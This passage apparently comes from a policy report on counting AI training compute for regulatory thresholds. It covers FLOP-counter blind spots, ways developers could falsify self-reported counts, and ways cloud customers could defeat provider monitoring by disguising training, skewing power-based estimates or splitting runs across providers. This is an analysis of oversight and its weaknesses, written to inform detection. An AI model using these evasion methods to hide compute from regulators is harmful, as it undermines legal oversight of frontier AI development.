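The worst errors come from custom code. Developers of large models often write their own kernels (small programs that run individual operations on a chip) because a well-tuned kernel saves time and memory. Many use a programming language called Triton. According to PyTorch, a custom kernel counts toward the total only if it has its own formula or can be broken into operations that have one. Developers are most likely to write custom kernels for the operations that use the most compute, so a missing formula can leave a large part of the total uncounted.

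The formula list can also be out of date. The list in version 2.6 has no entry for the operation that PyTorch uses to multiply 8-bit matrices. If a developer trained mostly in 8-bit format and used that version without adding a formula, the counter would probably miss most of the run's compute.

PyTorch's *FlopCounterMode* page documents a development version of the counter that can list the operations it skipped and how often each occurred. The list shows that a total is incomplete, but not by how much. The page also warns that, under the default setting, the counter adds up a Triton kernel's operations without running the kernel, which leaves the kernel's output unchanged. Leaving the counter on with that setting during a real training run could ruin the model.

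Many other operations have no formula either, including additions and functions that the program applies to each number separately. These gaps rarely matter. Updating 70 billion parameters at the end of a step might take 20 operations per parameter, or 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP in total, while the step's multiplications take 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP.

Attention is harder to count, and the counter tends to overestimate it. During training, a language model normally relates each token only to earlier ones, which roughly halves the work, but PyTorch's built-in formulas generally count every pair of tokens. In version 2.6, the formula for the backward pass also counts five matrix multiplications, one more than is mathematically necessary, because the usual attention kernels recompute one result instead of storing it.

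Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, represents each token with 8,192 numbers and trains on passages of 8,192 tokens. Attention should then add about 8% to the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP from the simple rule, but FlopCounterMode would add about 18%. Its total would be about 10% too high, which is within the European Commission's 30% margin. With passages of 131,072 tokens, the total would be about 73% too high. Developers usually use such long passages only for a short stage of training, so the effect on the whole run should be much smaller.

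The counter can be much more accurate than the rule on sparse models. If a model uses only 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, applying the rule to all of them overstates its compute tenfold. FlopCounterMode avoids this error because it reads the sizes of the multiplications that actually take place, unless the developer has written custom kernels for the sparse part of the model, as developers often do.

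A matrix can also be sparse in the sense of containing many zeros. PyTorch's formulas count operations as if every matrix were full. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that chips usually carry out the multiplications by zero anyway, in which case the count is correct. The count is too high only if the kernel skips the zeros. With the H100's sparsity feature, it would be double the number of operations performed.

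When the program recomputes part of the forward pass, the counter adds those operations to the total again. With full recomputation, FlopCounterMode would therefore give roughly 8 FLOP per parameter per token, even though it uses theoretical formulas. A developer who wants model FLOP has to subtract the repeated operations or count a step with recomputation switched off.

Casper and colleagues would rather count everything the chips did, including recomputation, because they expect developers to move work into whichever category the rules exempt. Under their proposal, FlopCounterMode's count would need no adjustment for recomputation, but it still could not count work done in other programs.

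Developers commonly generate synthetic data with separate software, perhaps on a different cluster. In the earlier example, a developer has a model write 100 samples and trains on the best 10. If the writing model and the trained model are the same size, generation takes about 20 FLOP per parameter for every token that ends up in training (ten tokens at 2 FLOP each), and training takes 6. A counter in the training program would record only 23% of the total. To count the rest, the developer has to run a counter in every program that contributes to the model and keep track of which programs those are.

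Another, much simpler source of factor-of-two errors is that engineers often count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single "multiply-accumulate". In *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter*, a discussion on PyTorch's developer forum, a user noticed that an early version of the counter did this and that its totals needed doubling. DeepSpeed's profiler counts FLOP and multiply-accumulates separately, so anyone who reports the multiply-accumulate count as FLOP will halve the model's reported compute, and the resulting number will still look plausible.

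### Reading the chip's own counters

PyTorch warns users not to treat FlopCounterMode's total, which is calculated from matrix sizes, as a hardware measurement. The performance counters built into a chip record events as they occur, so they can register tensor core work even in a custom kernel for which FlopCounterMode has no formula. But someone has to match their readings to the program to exclude recomputation and evaluations.

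How much reading these counters slows a program depends on how detailed the measurements are. *EROICA* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's Nsight Systems records a timeline of a whole program, while its Nsight Compute takes detailed measurements kernel by kernel. Some measurements require the profiler to run the same kernel again, because the chip can't collect everything at once. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) puts the slowdown from comprehensive profiling with NVIDIA's tools at 2 to 10 times. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives only 5% to 30% for fine-grained profilers, probably because it is referring to lighter tools.

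Rahman and Tajdari cite a far higher figure. They write that WAVE, a scheme for overseeing AI models without access to their code or data, adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a program's running time because it relies on Nsight Compute. With that overhead, the 23-day training run would take 13 to 54 times as long, or roughly ten months to three and a half years.

The slowdown range is Rahman and Tajdari's account of a result from Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026), who present WAVE in *Wave*. The code they published, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes scripts for measuring the slowdown, but its description gives no percentage. The range also may not carry over to training, because the published tests concern inference (running a finished model). These tests check whether a model is as large or as small as its operator claims, and some generate only two tokens.

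Even if the figure is right, it mainly shows that a debugging tool shouldn't run continuously for a month. Training steps are so alike that a developer could profile only one in every thousand. At the slowdowns Rahman and Tajdari cite, this would add between 1.2% and 5.3% to the length of the run.

### Cheaper ways to measure continuously

McDougall and colleagues take sampling much further with Penrose, a system that measures an occasional kernel on each chip and combines the results from many users. It uses only counters that don't require rerunning the kernel. In a simulation of 100,000 chips, the average slowdown was 0.045%. They designed Penrose to show chip makers how customers use their chips, so it produces statistics about popular programs rather than a total for one run. They didn't test the sampling on a single long run, but it should work there too, since the same kernels recur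 hundreds of thousands of times.

DCGM, the NVIDIA monitoring tool from the previous section, gives less detail but adds little overhead. NVIDIA recommends DCGM's profiling readings for continuous monitoring, but notes that they are averages over an interval and don't show which kernel was responsible. On older chips, some counters can't run at the same time as others. According to NVIDIA's *dcgm api profiling* documentation, chips from the H100's generation onward don't have this restriction.

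*Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) explains why averages on recent NVIDIA chips include short bursts of work. The chip accumulates its counters continuously, and the software compares two readings at least 100 milliseconds apart, so everything in between is counted. The software returns only percentages and doesn't let the user retrieve the raw counts, so anyone who wants a FLOP total has to convert the percentages back.

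*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) takes the first step for a whole fleet of chips by correcting tensor-core activity for clock speed, as in the previous section. It requires no change to the customer's program. But the result is a share of peak speed, and a program that mixes number formats has no single peak speed for converting that share into FLOP.

Large companies also trace individual kernels continuously, mostly to find out why training has slowed down. This used to produce too much data. *Flare* (2025) reports that PyTorch's standard profiler wrote 5.5 gigabytes per step when training a 70-billion-parameter model on 512 chips. At that rate, 100,000 steps would fill 550 terabytes. Flare avoids this by recording only the key operations, chiefly matrix multiplications and communication between chips.

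At Tencent, Zhou and colleagues compress the kernel records from about 10 megabytes to 2.7 kilobytes per process per step. With one process per chip, the 8,000-chip run would produce about 20 terabytes instead of 75,000. Their system has run on a cluster of more than 10,000 chips for over six months, with a slowdown of less than 2%. *SysOM-AI* (2026) describes a comparable system that Alibaba uses on more than 80,000 chips, with a slowdown below 0.4%.

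These systems are strong evidence that continuous measurement doesn't take too many resources for large training runs. But Alibaba's system, for example, records how long each kernel took, not how many operations it performed. Calculating FLOP from such a log would also require the sizes of the matrices, which are available inside the training program.

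## How could a developer falsify a count made inside its own process?

A developer that counts its own FLOP writes the training program, picks the counter, runs both and reports the result. Often it also administers the servers. Unless something outside the developer's control protects the count, it is only a detailed self-report that a regulator has to take on trust. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on self-reported compute. None of them has an independent technical way to confirm that a figure is accurate or that the developer disclosed every relevant run.

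### What an unprotected count is still good for

Honest mistakes probably cause more wrong totals than fraud does, and a step-by-step count helps an auditor find such mistakes much more than a bare total would. The auditor can check whether the FLOP per step, the number of steps, the parameter count and the token count are consistent. A missing kernel formula or a forgotten restart would show up as a mismatch.

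A detailed record also makes lying riskier. Suppose a developer trains the 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section on 30 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The run takes 1.26 × 10^25 model FLOP, which is over the European threshold. The developer reports 9.9 × 10^24 to appear below it. The true total is 27% above the reported one, which is within the European Commission's 30% margin.

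If the developer had sent only a rough estimate, it could say the estimate was imprecise, but that would be a poor excuse for a log of nearly 1.9 million steps with every count 21% too low. The margin is meant for honest estimates, so it doesn't cover a developer that knows the true total and reports a lower one.

A falsified count would also be hard to keep secret. Engineers use compute figures to plan training runs and diagnose slow ones, so several people would probably notice a false figure. Their messages and code changes could become evidence in an AI Office investigation that leads to a fine, though this risk deters a developer only if it expects to be investigated.

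### Where falsification can happen

A developer can falsify a report by leaving out some of the work, altering the counting code, changing the total afterwards, or omitting a whole run. Signing the log protects against some of these better than others. A signature is a code, calculated from the log's contents with a secret key, that stops matching if anyone later changes the log.

| What is false | What the regulator wrongly believes | What could expose it | Would signing the log help? |
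|---|---|---|---|
| The counter's scope | The total includes all the work that counts toward the threshold | A full list of the developer's jobs, and records of where the training data came from | No |
| The counting code | A standard tool produced the total | Repeating some steps with a clean copy of the counter | Only if the signature also covers the code |
| The stored or transmitted total | The reported total is the one the counter produced | Other copies of the log | Yes, if the developer can't sign a replacement |
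| The list of runs | The developer trained fewer or smaller models | Records of chips, power or billing | No, because an undeclared run has no log |

A developer can leave work outside the counter's scope without tampering with anything. For the original run of 15 trillion tokens, the counter correctly shows 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a quarter of those tokens were private synthetic data, and another model of the same size generated ten tokens for each one kept, generating them took a further 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Both amounts count under the European guidelines, so the total is about 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model over the threshold.

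*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how to build compliance checks into AI chips, describes a broader version of this problem. A developer can disguise the results of an earlier or parallel computation as ordinary outside data and feed them into a training run, so the count leaves out the compute that produced them. The study suggests that auditors inspect samples of the incoming data to confirm that people created it.

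Intent would be hard to prove in such a case. The developer could claim that the missing work fell into a category the European guidelines exclude, such as exploratory research. California's statute is vaguer, so a developer might leave out synthetic data in good faith.

Altering the counting code is harder to explain away. FlopCounterMode is open-source, and the developer can change it like any other part of its program, but the false total still has to look plausible. In the example with 30 trillion tokens, a total of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would imply that the model trained on only about 23.6 trillion. Anyone with access to the finished model can check its parameter count, so the developer would have to misstate the number of training tokens, which is much harder to establish from the model alone. It would also have to falsify its data records to match, and keep them consistent with everything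 else it told the regulator.

A regulator could ask the developer to repeat a few steps with a clean copy of the counter. This would be quick, since one step of this model takes about two seconds on 8,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. However, it would confirm only the compute per step. The regulator would still need evidence of how many steps the training run took and evidence that the program in the demonstration was the one that trained the model.

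A program with an altered counter can still produce a valid signature on a false total. Similarly, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a dedicated security chip may process its input correctly, but nobody can trust its output if someone has corrupted that input. Attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which code is running, is meant to address this problem.

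### What a signed log can protect

Signing helps most when the counter and its code are sound but the developer changes the total afterwards. A patent by the cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey covers a log of this kind for machines that an attacker might take over. The machine protects each entry with a secret key, derives the next key from it with a one-way calculation, and then discards the old key. An attacker who takes control of the machine can write false entries from then on, but can't change earlier entries without detection.

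Unlike this attacker, a dishonest developer controls the machine from the first log entry. In an email quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), a mailing-list post by Travis H., Kelsey acknowledged that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

Signed logs could still be useful if the developer had to send them to the regulator every day. Developers don't always know at the start that a model will cross a threshold, since they may extend a run that is going well. A developer that realised in March that its total would be too high couldn't lower the January entries it had already submitted. It would have to falsify entries as it submitted them, before it knew whether it needed to.

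### Runs that the developer never declares

A counter exists only in the programs where the developer has put it, so even a perfect counter can't reveal a run that the developer doesn't disclose. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a developer with its own data centre that claims to use 80% of its compute for inference and 20% for training, while using all of it for one training run. If that run took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer would declare 4 × 10^24, less than half the European threshold.

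The developer could also describe one long training run as several unrelated ones. Each count would be correct, but the claim that the counts belonged to different models would be false. O'Gara and colleagues warn of selective reporting more generally, and argue that an outsider needs to know which chips made up a training cluster before relying on measurements from it.

Outside records are the main defence against a falsified count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) both propose compute accounting, in which an inspector compares the declared uses of compute with the total for the whole site and looks for a large unexplained difference.

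### Customers who also administer the host

A customer that controls only its own program can falsify its count in any of these ways. But under a managed service, the provider has its own readings of chip activity, so a customer that left out half its compute would have to explain why the chips were more active than its count implied.

A customer that administers the host can interfere with those readings too. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) states that a host with full administrative control can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters. Current commercial AI chips have no usage log that would reveal such tampering, and even the H100 has no built-in way to seal a log against changes.

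A developer could reset the count, which would hide the work done before the reset, or suppress readings, which would leave a gap. A regulator who expected a continuous record could notice either. Forged readings are more dangerous because the record would look complete, and the regulator would believe that the chips had done less work than they had.

Monfared and colleagues assume that the counters are weak, and their experiments test a substitute for the counters rather than attacks on them. O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 workshop that included hardware security specialists, also consider performance counters weak because users can directly control and reset them. Ansari's low opinion of the counters, described earlier, rests on much the same reasoning. Resetting a counter is probably much easier than forging a month of readings on 8,000 chips so that they match one another and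 the building's power use.

The warning also applies more to some customers than to others. In three of the four situations Monfared and colleagues consider, the chip itself is untrusted, and the fourth uses NVIDIA's confidential computing mode. They don't consider the ordinary managed service, where only the customer's program is untrusted. The problem is most serious for developers that own their machines or rent whole servers with administrative rights.

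### Testing a chip without its counters

Monfared and colleagues tested timed puzzles as a substitute. An outside party sends the chip a task, such as multiplying large random matrices, and measures how long the answer takes. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer comes later. On an H100, larger language models running at the same time caused longer delays.

Another test fills 60 gigabytes of the chip's memory with random data and checks at unpredictable moments whether the data is still there. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's main memory instead. A customer running a very large model would have trouble passing, because the model and the test data both take up space in the chip's memory.

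These tests can indicate that a chip is busy without relying on its counters, but they don't give a FLOP total. The matrix puzzles also take computing power away from the customer's work, and the memory test takes up memory the customer may need. Monfared and colleagues didn't calculate how often the tests would give a wrong answer. For now, the tests might help a regulator challenge a claim that a chip was idle, but they couldn't establish whether a model's training compute exceeded a threshold.

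### The same problem in cloud billing

Computer scientists studied untrustworthy meters in cloud computing well before anyone proposed using cloud meters to enforce AI laws. Much of this work concerns the opposite worry, that the provider will overcharge. *Consumer Side Resource Accounting in the Cloud* points out that cloud providers measure their customers' use themselves, and that customers have no meter they can trust as they trust a utility meter. *Hardware-Assisted Secure Resource Accounting under a Vulnerable Hypervisor*, by Jin, Seol and colleagues, adds that virtual machines can hide the difference between the processor time and memory a customer appears to have and what the physical machine supplies. It proposes using hardware to check the allocation.

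*VERICOUNT* (Tople, Park and colleagues, 2019) addresses both dishonest customers and dishonest providers. A provider that controls the operating system could inflate the bill by running a customer's job more than once, and a meter outside the program would charge for every copy. The researchers therefore moved the meter inside the program, where it can tie each charge to the job the customer requested.

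That created the problem AI regulators would face with FlopCounterMode. The customer might not install the meter properly, or its program might overwrite the count, since the program and the meter share memory. VeriCount isolates the meter from both the provider and the customer. The program runs in Intel's SGX, a protected area of the processor that the operating system can't alter, and a special compiler keeps the rest of the program out of the meter's memory. Before the job starts, a separate checker verifies whether the customer has left the meter intact, and the provider refuses to run the job if it hasn't. In tests on real SGX hardware, the meter slowed programs by an average of 3.62%, compared with the same programs in SGX without it.

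VeriCount shows that a count made inside a customer's program doesn't have to depend on the customer's honesty. But it measures processor time, memory and data transfer, and it wasn't built to count FLOP across thousands of AI chips. Its guarantees also depend on SGX, which researchers have repeatedly broken, as Monfared and colleagues point out.

Tople and colleagues also assume that the customer and the provider won't collude, because a higher reading raises the customer's bill and the provider's revenue. This conflict largely disappears when the developer reports to a regulator. The provider charges the same rent whatever FLOP total the developer declares, and if it owns a stake in the developer, it may prefer the total to stay below the threshold too.

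## How could a customer mislead the provider's measurements?

A cloud customer can affect what its provider measures because it decides what the chips do, even though it can't edit the provider's bills or, under a managed service, the chip readings. The provider may misjudge how much compute the customer used, or mistake training for another kind of work. Even if it measures everything on its own machines correctly, it may miss part of a run that took place elsewhere.

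### Misjudging the amount of compute

A customer can lower its compute ceiling only by renting fewer chips or returning them sooner. It has more influence over any estimate below the ceiling, because such an estimate depends on how hard the chips worked. If the provider can't read the chips' activity counters, its main alternative is to measure how much power the chips draw.

In 2026, a researcher tested how well power readings predict FLOP. The first tests used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board that draws at most 25 watts. Later ones used a pair of V100s, data-centre chips two generations older than the H100. The method assumes that each operation takes a roughly constant amount of energy:

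FLOP ≈ (energy above idle − energy for moving data − fixed overhead) ÷ energy per FLOP

The researcher wrote sample training programs and counted their FLOP with PyTorch's FlopCounterMode. They used about two-thirds of the programs to fit the formula's constants and the rest to test it.

| | Jetson board | Two V100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training configurations | 21 | 88 |
| Number format | 32-bit | 16-bit |
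| Typical error on honest runs | 4.5% (mean) | 10.4% (median) |
| Median error in the strongest adversarial test | Not tested | About 25% |
| Worst underestimate in an adversarial test | Not tested | 41% |

The averages include some larger errors. The researcher repeated the Jetson test 200 times with different programs held back, and in 59% of the repeats the estimate for at least one of the seven held-back programs was off by more than 10%.

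On the V100s, power alone gave a median error of 12.9%, lower than the 15.1% from combining power with memory traffic and traffic between the chips. This helps providers, which can measure power even on servers that the customer administers. Replacing the formula with a small neural network reduced the error to 10.4%, but the network was also the easiest version to mislead.

The 70-billion-parameter model trained on 30 trillion tokens needs 1.26 × 10^25 model FLOP. If the provider underestimated this by 10.4%, it would still put the run above the European threshold, at 1.13 × 10^25. Underestimates of 25% and 41% would put the run below it, at 9.5 × 10^24 and 7.4 × 10^24. An error of 25% is hardly better than guesswork, since a provider that assumed 40% utilisation would be off by at most a third if the true figure were between 30% and 50%.

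Most of the adversarial tests barely changed the error. In one test, though, the monitoring program mistook a single run for four separate jobs. A provider that adds up all the compute a customer uses would still get the total right, but not the size of the largest run.

These figures are only rough guides. The same person built the estimator and designed the attacks, so the attacker knew more about the system than a real customer would. But a company with a large budget might find better attacks. The sample programs trained on random tokens, and nobody checked whether the altered programs could have produced a useful model.

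The researcher also assumed that the attacker would not tamper with the readings. On the V100s, NVIDIA's software reported power from the chips' sensors, and a customer with administrative rights could interfere with that software. A provider would need to repeat the tests with a separate power meter, which would also measure the power used by the rest of the server.

The number format could cause a large error even with an honest customer. At full speed, an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones within the same power limit. An estimator calibrated on 16-bit training would therefore probably underestimate the compute used in an 8-bit run, perhaps by as much as half. The V100 can't train in 8-bit format, so the experiments couldn't test this.

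### Misjudging the kind of work

Even an accurate total for compute used doesn't show whether the customer was training a model or using one to answer questions from the public. Workload classification means inferring which it was from telemetry.

A snapshot of the chips' activity isn't enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari looked at how much arithmetic different programs do for each byte they fetch from memory, and 101 of 286 programs that weren't training fell within the range typical of training. They therefore built a classifier that detects patterns over 30-second periods, using nine readings that NVML provides once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use.

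The data came from 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, nearly half of them disguised. The others were inference or work unrelated to AI, such as scientific simulation and video processing. The classifier was correct about 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other work as training.

The classifier also worked well on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight of the chip models and tested it on undisguised work running on the ninth, it was at least 99.4% accurate.

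### What a 3% false-positive rate means for a provider

A provider would apply the classifier to far more work than the experiment did. If 8,000 chips spent a month answering users' questions, about 245 of them would look like training chips at any given moment. The provider wouldn't act on a single 30-second window. It could wait until most windows in an hour looked like training, which would remove nearly all the errors if they were random. But a program that resembles training for half a minute probably resembles it for the next half-minute too.

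Training runs are also much rarer in a data centre than they were in the experiment. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are training runs, and the classifier's error rates hold for whole jobs. The classifier would find all 10 but also flag about 30 other jobs, so three out of four alerts would be false. In the experiment, where 62% of the runs were training, only 2.6% of the alerts were false.

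Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that even a 5% error rate could be too high in practice because of the possible consequences of wrongly reporting a customer. They suggest asking large customers to declare their work, comparing the declarations with the classifier's results, and following up when those results are uncertain. The provider can also limit its checks to customers whose compute ceiling is above the threshold.

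Another option is to adjust how much evidence the classifier needs before it raises an alert. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a provider would, because each false alarm could upset one of the provider's customers. If the law leaves this setting to providers, some training runs will probably go unnoticed.

The false-positive rate could be different in a real data centre. The experiments didn't include inference for many users at once, which is what the largest inference customers do. They also used at most eight chips at a time, and the average run lasted less than three minutes. Very large training runs may be easier to recognise, because thousands of chips have to exchange results at regular intervals, but this hasn't been tested yet.

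### How well disguises work

Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training, testing them against a classifier and retraining it on the disguises it had missed. The first version of the classifier, trained only on undisguised work, recognised between 6% and 96% of the training in the first round, depending on the disguise, and completely missed one of the second round's disguises. After retraining, the classifier recognised every disguise it had already seen.

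A provider will also face disguises that nobody has catalogued. To simulate this, the researchers repeatedly trained the classifier without one family of disguises, then tested it on that family. Accuracy averaged 95.2% across 18 families. For two more families, the attacker could study the classifier's inner workings, and accuracy fell to 87% for one and 43% for the other.

The 43% came from small fine-tuning jobs, which use far less compute than training a large model from scratch. Accuracy was at least 99.6% for disguised training on several chips, which is closer to what a threshold is meant to catch. That result covers only four families of disguise, and the researchers didn't test attackers who write their own kernels, as developers of large models often do.

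Rahman and Tajdari argue that physical constraints give the provider an advantage in the long run. For the same number of tokens, training takes about three times as much energy as inference because of the backward pass, and a customer can't avoid this by disguising the workload. But the provider doesn't know how many tokens the customer processed. A customer that used three times the expected energy could claim it had served three times as many users. Total energy use is therefore better evidence of how much work the chips did than of whether they were doing training or inference.

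Some disguises use extra power. A test of 49 workloads on a desktop computer compared the chip's own power reading, reported through NVML, with a meter at the wall socket. The rest of the computer used about 70 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts during some disguised runs, because the disguise kept the main processor busy. The NVML reading didn't include this extra power, but a reading from a meter on the server would.

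Even a perfect training detector would miss the generation of private synthetic data, which counts toward the European threshold but is inference.

### Which customers the results apply to

The results depend on what the customer controls. Rahman and Tajdari consider two adversaries. The "cloud tenant" rents chips and controls its own software, but not the operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. The "hardware operator" owns or runs the machines and controls all the software on them. The results hold against a hardware operator only if special hardware prevents it from switching off or faking the readings.

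Many cloud customers fall between the two, because they rent the chips but also administer the driver that NVML depends on. The published accuracy therefore applies to managed services and similar arrangements, but not necessarily to everyone who rents chips.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which an operator fabricates readings or replays readings from a permitted job while a hidden one runs. The researchers therefore attached a current probe, owned by the verifier, to the power supply of a single chip. They recorded 1,610 traces of the current, 680 of them from adversarial runs. A provider could install such probes without the customer's cooperation because it owns the servers.

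### Seeing only part of a run

A provider can judge the amount and kind of work correctly and still miss a large run if the customer spreads it over several accounts or companies. This is called structuring, after breaking up a large payment so that each part stays below the amount a bank must report. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes how a developer might split a run in time, with each provider continuing from the last one's partly trained model, or in space, with several providers working on the same model at once.

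Suppose a developer rents 8,000 H100s for ten days from each of four providers in turn, at 40% utilisation. Each provider records about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the European threshold. The whole run comes to 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

None of the four totals looks suspicious, but the speed does, because at 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s this customer would reach the threshold in 37 days. This is why Heim and colleagues want providers to record FLOP/s too. Splitting a run over time reduces the total each provider records, but the developer still needs just as many chips at once to finish on schedule.

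Seferis and Fist turn this into a procedure. The provider compares each job with limits on total compute, computing speed and the speed of the connections between servers. If a job exceeds all three, the provider classes it as training, and if it exceeds only one or two, as possible training. Someone then adds up each customer's possible training jobs that run one after another, or that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. Customers whose combined compute or speed is too high get a closer inspection.

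The limit for each job has to be low to catch the parts of a divided training run. Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 operations per job, which is 1% of the American threshold of 10^26. For the European threshold, 1% would be 10^23 operations, which 100 H100s can perform in a month at 40% utilisation.

Seferis and Fist also want the speed limit to be low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. For a training run of 10^25 FLOP over three years, the limit would be about 270 H100s. They can accept many false alarms because they expect only a few companies to be large enough to attract attention. That may be true at the American threshold, but a limit of 270 chips would probably catch many companies doing nothing unusual.

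Seferis and Fist didn't test the procedure on real records. They argue from assumptions about what providers can do, including that disguise can only add activity and never reduce a job's compute, speed or traffic. The assumption holds for allocation records, since no disguise changes how many chips the customer rented, but not for power-based estimates, as the 41% underestimate shows. A developer can also reduce traffic by choosing a training method that needs less of it.

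### What sharing records would require

No single provider in the example could find out that the run continued elsewhere. A company can fairly easily detect a run that moves between its own data centres, because it can compare their records. If the run moves between companies, either the providers or a central body must combine the records.

To add up a customer's compute, providers would first have to agree on who the customer is. Seferis and Fist propose using customer identifiers instead of legal names to protect privacy. That works only if every provider gives a company the same identifier, even when it rents through a subsidiary. Providers would also have to report chip type, number format, start and end times, and measured or assumed utilisation in the same way. Otherwise, differences in method could make the total wrong.

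Heim and colleagues add that records of training runs are commercially sensitive and exchanging them could raise antitrust problems. Reporting to a public body would keep the details from providers that compete with the customer, but if the customer used providers in several countries, each country would have to allow the transfer. Seferis and Fist consider the politics the main obstacle, since the providers already have most of the data.

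The combined records would still not prove that the jobs trained the same model. A customer that trained four unrelated models at four providers would have the same totals as the developer in the example. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would need evidence that one job started from the model the previous job produced, such as a file transfer of the right size at the right time.

Heim and colleagues also argue that structuring is less practical than it sounds. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as the previous one. If lawmakers set the threshold slightly above today's models, the developer of the next generation would have to split its run among more than ten providers. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can handle such runs.

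The argument is sound for a run far above the threshold but much weaker for one just above it. A developer that needs 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could stay below the European threshold at each of two providers by buying 6 × 10^24 FLOP from each. It might not need a second provider if it could open two accounts with the same one under different names.

### Training one model in many places

Splitting a training run across separate locations used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange results after every step. Newer methods let each group of chips train its own copy of the model for several steps and then average the copies. Rahman (2026) calculates in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that this can work over internet connections of 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre.

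Rahman simulated a developer that owns many small groups of machines, each no more powerful than 16 H100s, and trains for about two years. The simulation gives the cheapest way to reach each threshold:

| Target (FLOP) | Groups of machines | Hardware cost | Centralised FLOP for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
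| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column is lower than the target in the larger runs mainly because each group has limited memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model for longer than would be ideal.

The targets also exclude the compute wasted when copies drift apart. At the 10^25 target, efficiency is only about 37%, so the chips would perform around 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. AI laws count the operations performed, so this run would cross the European threshold well before it finished. Someone who could add up the compute of all 34 groups would detect it more easily than an ordinary run with the same useful compute, but each group alone would perform only about 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

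The simulation concerns hardware that the developer owns and never registers. If the developer rented the same machines, the provider would have billing records for all of them and would again have to link those records. But the provider could no longer assume that two groups of chips worked on different models just because they had no fast connection between them.

Seferis and Fist think the remaining traffic would reveal such a run. They argue that training normally exchanges almost no data with the outside world, so regular exchanges would stand out even if the developer reduced the traffic a thousandfold. They concede an exception for methods that need almost no communication, such as training specialised parts of a model separately and combining them at the end.

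Rahman is much less optimistic about detection through traffic. In the simulation, each group needs less than 40 megabits per second, and the developer can vary the timing without slowing the training. Rahman is considering internet providers, which see only encrypted traffic from scattered addresses. A cloud provider has a better chance because it can compare the traffic with what the chips are doing. Still, 40 megabits per second is at most 430 gigabytes a day, which wouldn't look odd for a customer that also offers a public service.

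Seferis and Fist rely on distributed training experiments with models of up to a billion parameters, but there is now evidence from a much larger one. Rahman cites Covenant-72B, a 72.7-billion-parameter model that several groups trained together over the internet. Its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing rather than waiting for data. However, the training used only 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the European threshold, and Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on much smaller experiments, with at most 16 copies of the model. The figures for 10^26 FLOP are therefore largely extrapolated.

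### Does evasion cost too much?

Heim and colleagues point out that disguising a training run usually makes it less efficient, and that on a run costing tens of millions of dollars the loss might outweigh the benefit. Rahman and Tajdari go further and call disguise economically unviable at the largest scale. If a disguise halved the speed of training, a 23-day run on 10,000 chips would take 46 days and the rent would double.

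This argument is more convincing for some kinds of evasion than for others. Misleading a power-based estimate may take very little extra compute. The V100 experiments allowed the attacker at most twice the normal chip-hours, and some of the most effective attacks ran about as efficiently as honest training. Splitting a run in time also adds little overhead, and Seferis and Fist consider it the form of structuring with the least overhead because the training itself hardly changes.

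Hiding the kind of work probably wastes more computing capacity, but nobody has established how much more. Rahman and Tajdari leave it to future work to measure how much speed attackers who know the classifier would lose. The loss would also vary between companies. A company that already runs a large inference business has other work for its chips, so it would waste less than one that only trains models.

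According to Rahman, distributed training costs about three times as much as centralised training at 10^25 FLOP, or around $20 million extra in hardware. A European developer who spent this to avoid evaluations, incident reports and security measures would still risk a large fine if the AI Office found out, so complying would probably be cheaper. This comparison would change if a law banned large runs instead of attaching duties to them.

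The cost would be higher still at the current pace of AI progress. Rahman bases the two-year limit on the assumption that regulation has slowed the field. Without that slowdown, a run of more than about four and a half months would do worse than one started later with better chips and methods. Rahman says that six-month runs would still exceed the thresholds comfortably, but the 34 groups in the simulation need the full two years to reach 10^25. To finish in four and a half months, the developer would need more than five times as much hardware, and adding groups makes each one less efficient.

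## Can secure hardware make an inside count trustworthy?

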